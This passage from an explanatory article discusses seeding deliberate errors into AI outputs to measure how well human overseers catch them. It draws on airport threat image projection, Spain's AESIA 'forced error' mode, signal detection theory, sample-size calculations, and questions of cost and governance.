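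The same effect should make oversight harder as AI systems improve. If a vendor cuts its system's error rate from 5% to 1%, staff will probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. A test with many seeded errors will also make staff look more alert than they usually are. To avoid this, an organisation can keep seeded cases rare, or it can add them permanently, as airports do, so that staff are tested under their normal working conditions.

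### Spain's "forced error" mode

The guide to human oversight from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, proposes something similar for AI. Section 4.2.4 describes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people rely on it too much. In one example, a system that manages insulin pumps proposes an unsuitable dose. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one.

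Under the guide, the provider builds the mode and makes sure it works only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real error. The deployer runs it before the system goes live and again during training, with data and cases like those in real use, then analyses how its staff respond.

This is close to a joint test, because it uses the real interface and the people who will oversee the system. It's also more practical than asking a hospital to invent wrong outputs for software it didn't build. But a doctor in a test environment has no queue of patients and may guess why she is there. The guide isn't binding. It also doesn't specify how many errors to include or how many a doctor should catch, so a deployer could show each doctor one obviously wrong dose and report that everybody passed.

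### Poor detection or reluctance to object?

Suppose a team catches 80% of seeded errors in spring and rejects 10% of correct outputs. Over the summer, the builder updates the interface and the employer raises productivity targets. In autumn, the team catches 50% of seeded errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs, and each organisation blames the other's change.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study baggage screening, can help to narrow this down. A "hit" is an error that the overseer rejects, and a "false alarm" is a correct output that she rejects. The theory separates how well people can tell errors from correct outputs, called d′ (pronounced "d prime"), from how ready they are to reject anything at all:

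d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. z is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −1.28 for 10%, so d′ in spring was 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. A team that guessed would have a d′ of 0.

The leaning, usually written as c, is minus half the sum of the same two numbers. Zero means no leaning, and a higher number means people are readier to accept.

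| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (hits) | 80% | 50% |
| Correct outputs rejected (false alarms) | 10% | 5% |
| Ability to tell them apart (d′) | 2.12 | 1.64 |
| Leaning towards acceptance (c) | 0.22 | 0.82 |

The team has become readier to accept and less able to tell right from wrong. If only its readiness to accept had changed, a false alarm rate of 5% would go with a hit rate of about 68%. So roughly 12 points of the 30-point drop in the hit rate come from the greater readiness to accept, and 18 from the weaker ability to tell right from wrong.

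A drop in d′ points first to the interface, because staff can't tell good outputs from bad ones if the screen hides what they need to know. If staff become more inclined to accept outputs, the first thing to check is incentives, such as targets that reward speed or a manager who complains about overrides. In this example, the builder's update would be the first thing to investigate.

Neither inference is certain. Rushed people read less carefully, so the new targets could have lowered d′ as well. An interface can also change people's leaning, for instance by making rejecting an output slower than accepting it. The AI's remaining errors may also have become subtler or rarer. *XRIndex*, a paper on a test for choosing baggage screeners, notes that rarity seems to change people's leaning but not their d′, so a more accurate AI could make staff readier to accept its outputs even if their targets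 had not changed. The calculation also assumes that people's impressions of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true.

### Two interfaces and two groups of overseers

The two organisations would learn more by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the builder has an old interface and a new one, and tries both on its own testers and on a customer's staff during normal shifts. These are invented hit rates:

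| | Old interface | New interface | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's testers | 85% | 86% | 1 point |
| Customer's staff | 55% | 75% | 20 points |

A builder that used only its own testers would see a gain of one point and might well drop the redesign. An employer that tested its staff only on the old interface would see 55% and might pay for more training. Only the full table shows that the redesign raises the staff's score by 20 points.

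This could happen if the old interface hid the reasons for each output behind a link that the testers always opened but busy staff rarely did, and the new one shows them beside the output.

For a fair comparison, the organisations should assign people to the old and new interfaces at random instead of giving the new one to volunteers, who may be keener. Staff who have used the old interface for a year also need some practice with the new one before the test.

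The table can't show why staff did 30 points worse than the testers on the old interface, because the two groups differ in both who they are and how they work. Adding a group of the customer's staff who use the old interface in a quiet room, with no other duties, could help separate these causes. If they catch 80% of errors there, working conditions account for about 25 of the 30 points, and the employer should look at its rota. If they catch only 60%, training or experience probably matters more.

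The organisations also need to count false alarms. Suppose staff reject 5% of correct outputs with the old interface. If that rises to about 14% with the new one, d′ hasn't changed, and the redesign has only made staff more suspicious. That might still be worthwhile if missed errors do serious harm, but staff are no better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. Counting false alarms takes little extra work, because somebody only has to recheck the outputs that staff rejected.

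### How many seeded cases?

To estimate a hit rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a test needs about 96 seeded errors:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² = 96

The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level. The two 0.5s come from assuming a hit rate of 50%, which is the hardest to measure precisely, and the 0.1 is the margin of error.

This would be enough if each error went to a different person. If each overseer gets 10, the test needs more cases, because some people are better at the job than others and ten answers from one person provide less information than ten answers from ten people. If the results for any two cases that the same person reviews have a correlation of 0.1, the number of cases has to rise by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 182. Nineteen overseers with 10 cases each would be enough.

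Assuming a correlation of 0.1 may be too cautious. The figures from Buser and colleagues imply a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02 between results from the same screener. At 0.02, a test would need 12 overseers instead of 19. But those screeners had all passed the same selection, training and certification, and nurses or recruiters may differ more from one another.

With 19 different people in each of the four groups, the full test would need 76 overseers and 760 seeded errors. The margin of error on the staff's 20-point gain would be about 13 points, so the organisations could be confident that the new interface helped, but they wouldn't know whether it helped a little or a lot. The staff's gain is 19 points larger than the testers', with a margin of error of about 16 points, so the test is barely large enough to show that the redesign helps staff more than testers. If staff used both interfaces,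 in different weeks and in random order, the customer would have to provide only half as many people.

Each person's 10 cases should come from a larger pool. If all 19 saw the same 10, one unusually hard case would lower everybody's score, and the results would depend more on those 10 cases than on the staff.

Seeding errors into reviewers' normal work takes much less staff time than an experiment away from work. A reviewer who handles 80 cases a day, at six minutes each, would see 10 seeded errors among 500 cases in a little over six days. She would have reviewed the other 490 cases anyway, so the test would add one hour of work for her and 19 hours for all 19 reviewers.

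### Who writes the cases and who sees the results

Neither side should write the test cases alone. The builder knows how its system tends to fail, but it has a reason to choose errors that its interface displays clearly. The staffing organisation knows which mistakes hurt its own patients or applicants, but if it wants a discount it might choose errors that nobody could catch. In the United Kingdom, an outside company, QinetiQ, creates and manages the items used as fictional threats at airports. It also reviews the image libraries that other companies make from them, on behalf of the aviation regulator and the transport ministry, as its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* explains. QinetiQ has an interest in recommending this arrangement, but the principle is sound.

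In a reasonable test for AI, each side would propose real errors from its own records, and an outsider would choose among them. Two specialists should independently agree on the right response to every case. The outsider should also vary the selection. Co and colleagues note that Leapfrog gives each hospital a slightly different test of equal difficulty so that hospitals can't share answers.

The overseer should learn the result of each case immediately, as screeners do. Her employer should see the results for each team, and the builder should see which kinds of error people missed on each screen, but not who missed them. Both organisations should keep a copy of the full record, because otherwise the one that holds it controls the evidence.

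Ten cases are too few to judge one person. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining. A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the differences between people's scores reflect real differences in performance, and reaching it took an average of 214 images per person. A staffing organisation that punished people over 10 cases would repeat the mistake that moderation firms may have made with small audit samples, and would give its staff good reason to warn each other about seeded cases.

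Publishing the results could help buyers choose. Leapfrog publishes hospitals' results, but taking part is voluntary. In 2026 it stopped giving overall safety grades to 450 hospitals that hadn't completed its recent surveys. A federal court had ruled in favour of five such hospitals, and Leapfrog applied the change to all of them while it appealed. A voluntary scheme will probably miss many of the organisations that would score badly.

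### Protecting real people from seeded errors

Airports can add fictional threats to live baggage screening because the system reveals each one before the bag moves on. AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments. Whether live work or a test environment is safer depends on how quickly an output affects somebody and whether the software can reliably withdraw it.

In hiring, there is usually time to remove a seeded case before anyone acts on it. A fictional applicant could join a shortlist of 20 as a 21st name, so that no real applicant loses a place, and the software could remove her before any invitations go out. A moderation tool could display a seeded post that was never online. In both settings, somebody should check at the end of the day that every seeded case has been removed.

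Live seeding is harder in hospitals, because a false alert about a real patient could lead to needless treatment and take a nurse away from other patients for ten minutes. A fictional patient wouldn't fool a ward nurse, who knows who is in her beds. It might work for someone who monitors a long list of patients remotely, like the Duke nurse with the tablet, provided that the software reveals the test before she phones a doctor. For ward nurses, a hospital could replay past cases on a copy of the system during a normal shift, with a colleague covering the beds. This is less realistic than live seeding, but much closer to normal work than a classroom exercise.

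Staff should know that seeded cases exist, but not when they will appear. The airport's screeners knew that the system was monitoring them this way. Secret testing might give a slightly more natural result the first time, but staff would soon find out.

### When to repeat the test, and who pays

Classen and colleagues advise hospitals to test their prescribing software at least once a year or after upgrades, and to share the results with the vendor. Co and colleagues think AI tools may need testing more often, because their performance can drift as the data they receive changes.

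Repeated tests may also lead to improvement. *Assessing the safety of electronic health records* (Holmgren, Co and colleagues, 2020) found that hospitals averaged 55.2% the first year they took Leapfrog's test and 70.3% the eighth year. Part of that difference may come from which hospitals kept taking the test, since a hospital that volunteers eight times probably cares more about safety than most. Some hospitals may also have become better at the test itself.

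For a joint test, the two organisations could agree on triggers in advance:

- The builder releases an update that changes the overseers' job enough to require new training.
- The staffing organisation changes the alert threshold, raises the workload by more than a quarter or replaces a large part of the team.
- A year has passed since the last test.

The figure of a quarter is arbitrary, but setting one in the contract is better than arguing after every change. Not every trigger needs a full test. Thirty seeded cases, each with a different overseer, give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, which is enough to notice a drop from 75% to 40%. If the result looks bad, the organisations can run the full test.

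The builder should pay for the seeding function and most of the case library, because it can reuse them with every customer. The staffing organisation should pay for its own staff's time, and the two could split the outsider's fee. Whoever triggers an extra test should pay for it. A builder that releases six major updates a year would then pay to check them, and an employer that cuts its team by a third would pay to find out how that affected oversight.

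### Won't staff learn to spot the test cases?

Seeded cases can look artificial, and some reviewers will spot them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested the effect of this by showing 83 professional screeners images from a large European airport. In about one image in six, the fictional threat lay at an odd angle to the other objects, and screeners found these threats more easily. Without those images, the airport's detection rate of 88% would have been only about one point lower.

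Easy cases distorted the score more. The detection rate was about 10 points lower when the researchers left out images where the system had put the threat in a nearly empty bag or tray, which made it easy to see. Real attackers would probably choose a full bag. An organisation that writes seeded cases for an AI system should therefore worry at least as much about making them too easy as about making them look fake.

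Familiarity with the test images can also distort the results. Over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found more and more of the projected images, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at the job or had learned the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy ones when the average score approaches 90%, because the test then barely distinguishes good screeners from excellent ones. They also recommend that airports continue covert tests with real objects. The equivalent for AI oversight would be to compare the seeded results with real errors found later through complaints or patients' records.

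### What if nobody agrees on the right answer?

Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions, and that no decision can satisfy them all. A seeded case therefore needs an error that specialists would agree on, such as a shortlist that leaves out the best-qualified applicant because the software misread her CV. A shortlist with three women and four men can't be used, because specialists would disagree about whether the recruiter should change it.

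For disputed cases, the organisations can test consistency instead. They could show two recruiters the same shortlist, or show one recruiter, some weeks apart, two CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. If her decisions change with the name, something is wrong, whichever definition of fairness she prefers. They could also check whether she refers hard cases to a colleague, if that is the employer's policy.

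Seeded cases will not cover every error. If specialists agree on 70% of an AI system's likely errors, the hit rate from seeded cases applies only to that 70%, which will tend to be the more obvious errors. The organisations should state this limit when they report the hit rate, because a manager who sees "75% of errors caught" will otherwise assume it means 75% of all errors.

### Can small customers afford it?

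Langer and colleagues warn that uncertainty about how to comply could discourage small businesses from using AI, and a compulsory joint test could make that worse. Cost is one obstacle, and another is that a clinic with four nurses has too few people for a precise result, however many cases they review. If each nurse reviews 48 seeded errors, the total is 192, slightly more than in the test with 19 overseers, but the margin of error is 17 points instead of 10. With the same correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of cases would leave it at 15 or 16 points.

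Small customers would do better to pool their results. Five clinics with four nurses each could together produce an estimate about as precise as a large hospital's, and the vendor could organise the test and supply the cases. But the pooled figure would describe a typical clinic, and the Leapfrog scores show how much sites can differ even within one hospital group. Each clinic should therefore also run a short check of its own settings, similar to the Leapfrog test, which takes most hospitals two or three hours, and a few seeded cases to catch a complete failure. Even an imprecise result would reveal a problem if one clinic's nurses missed eight errors out of ten while the others missed two or three.
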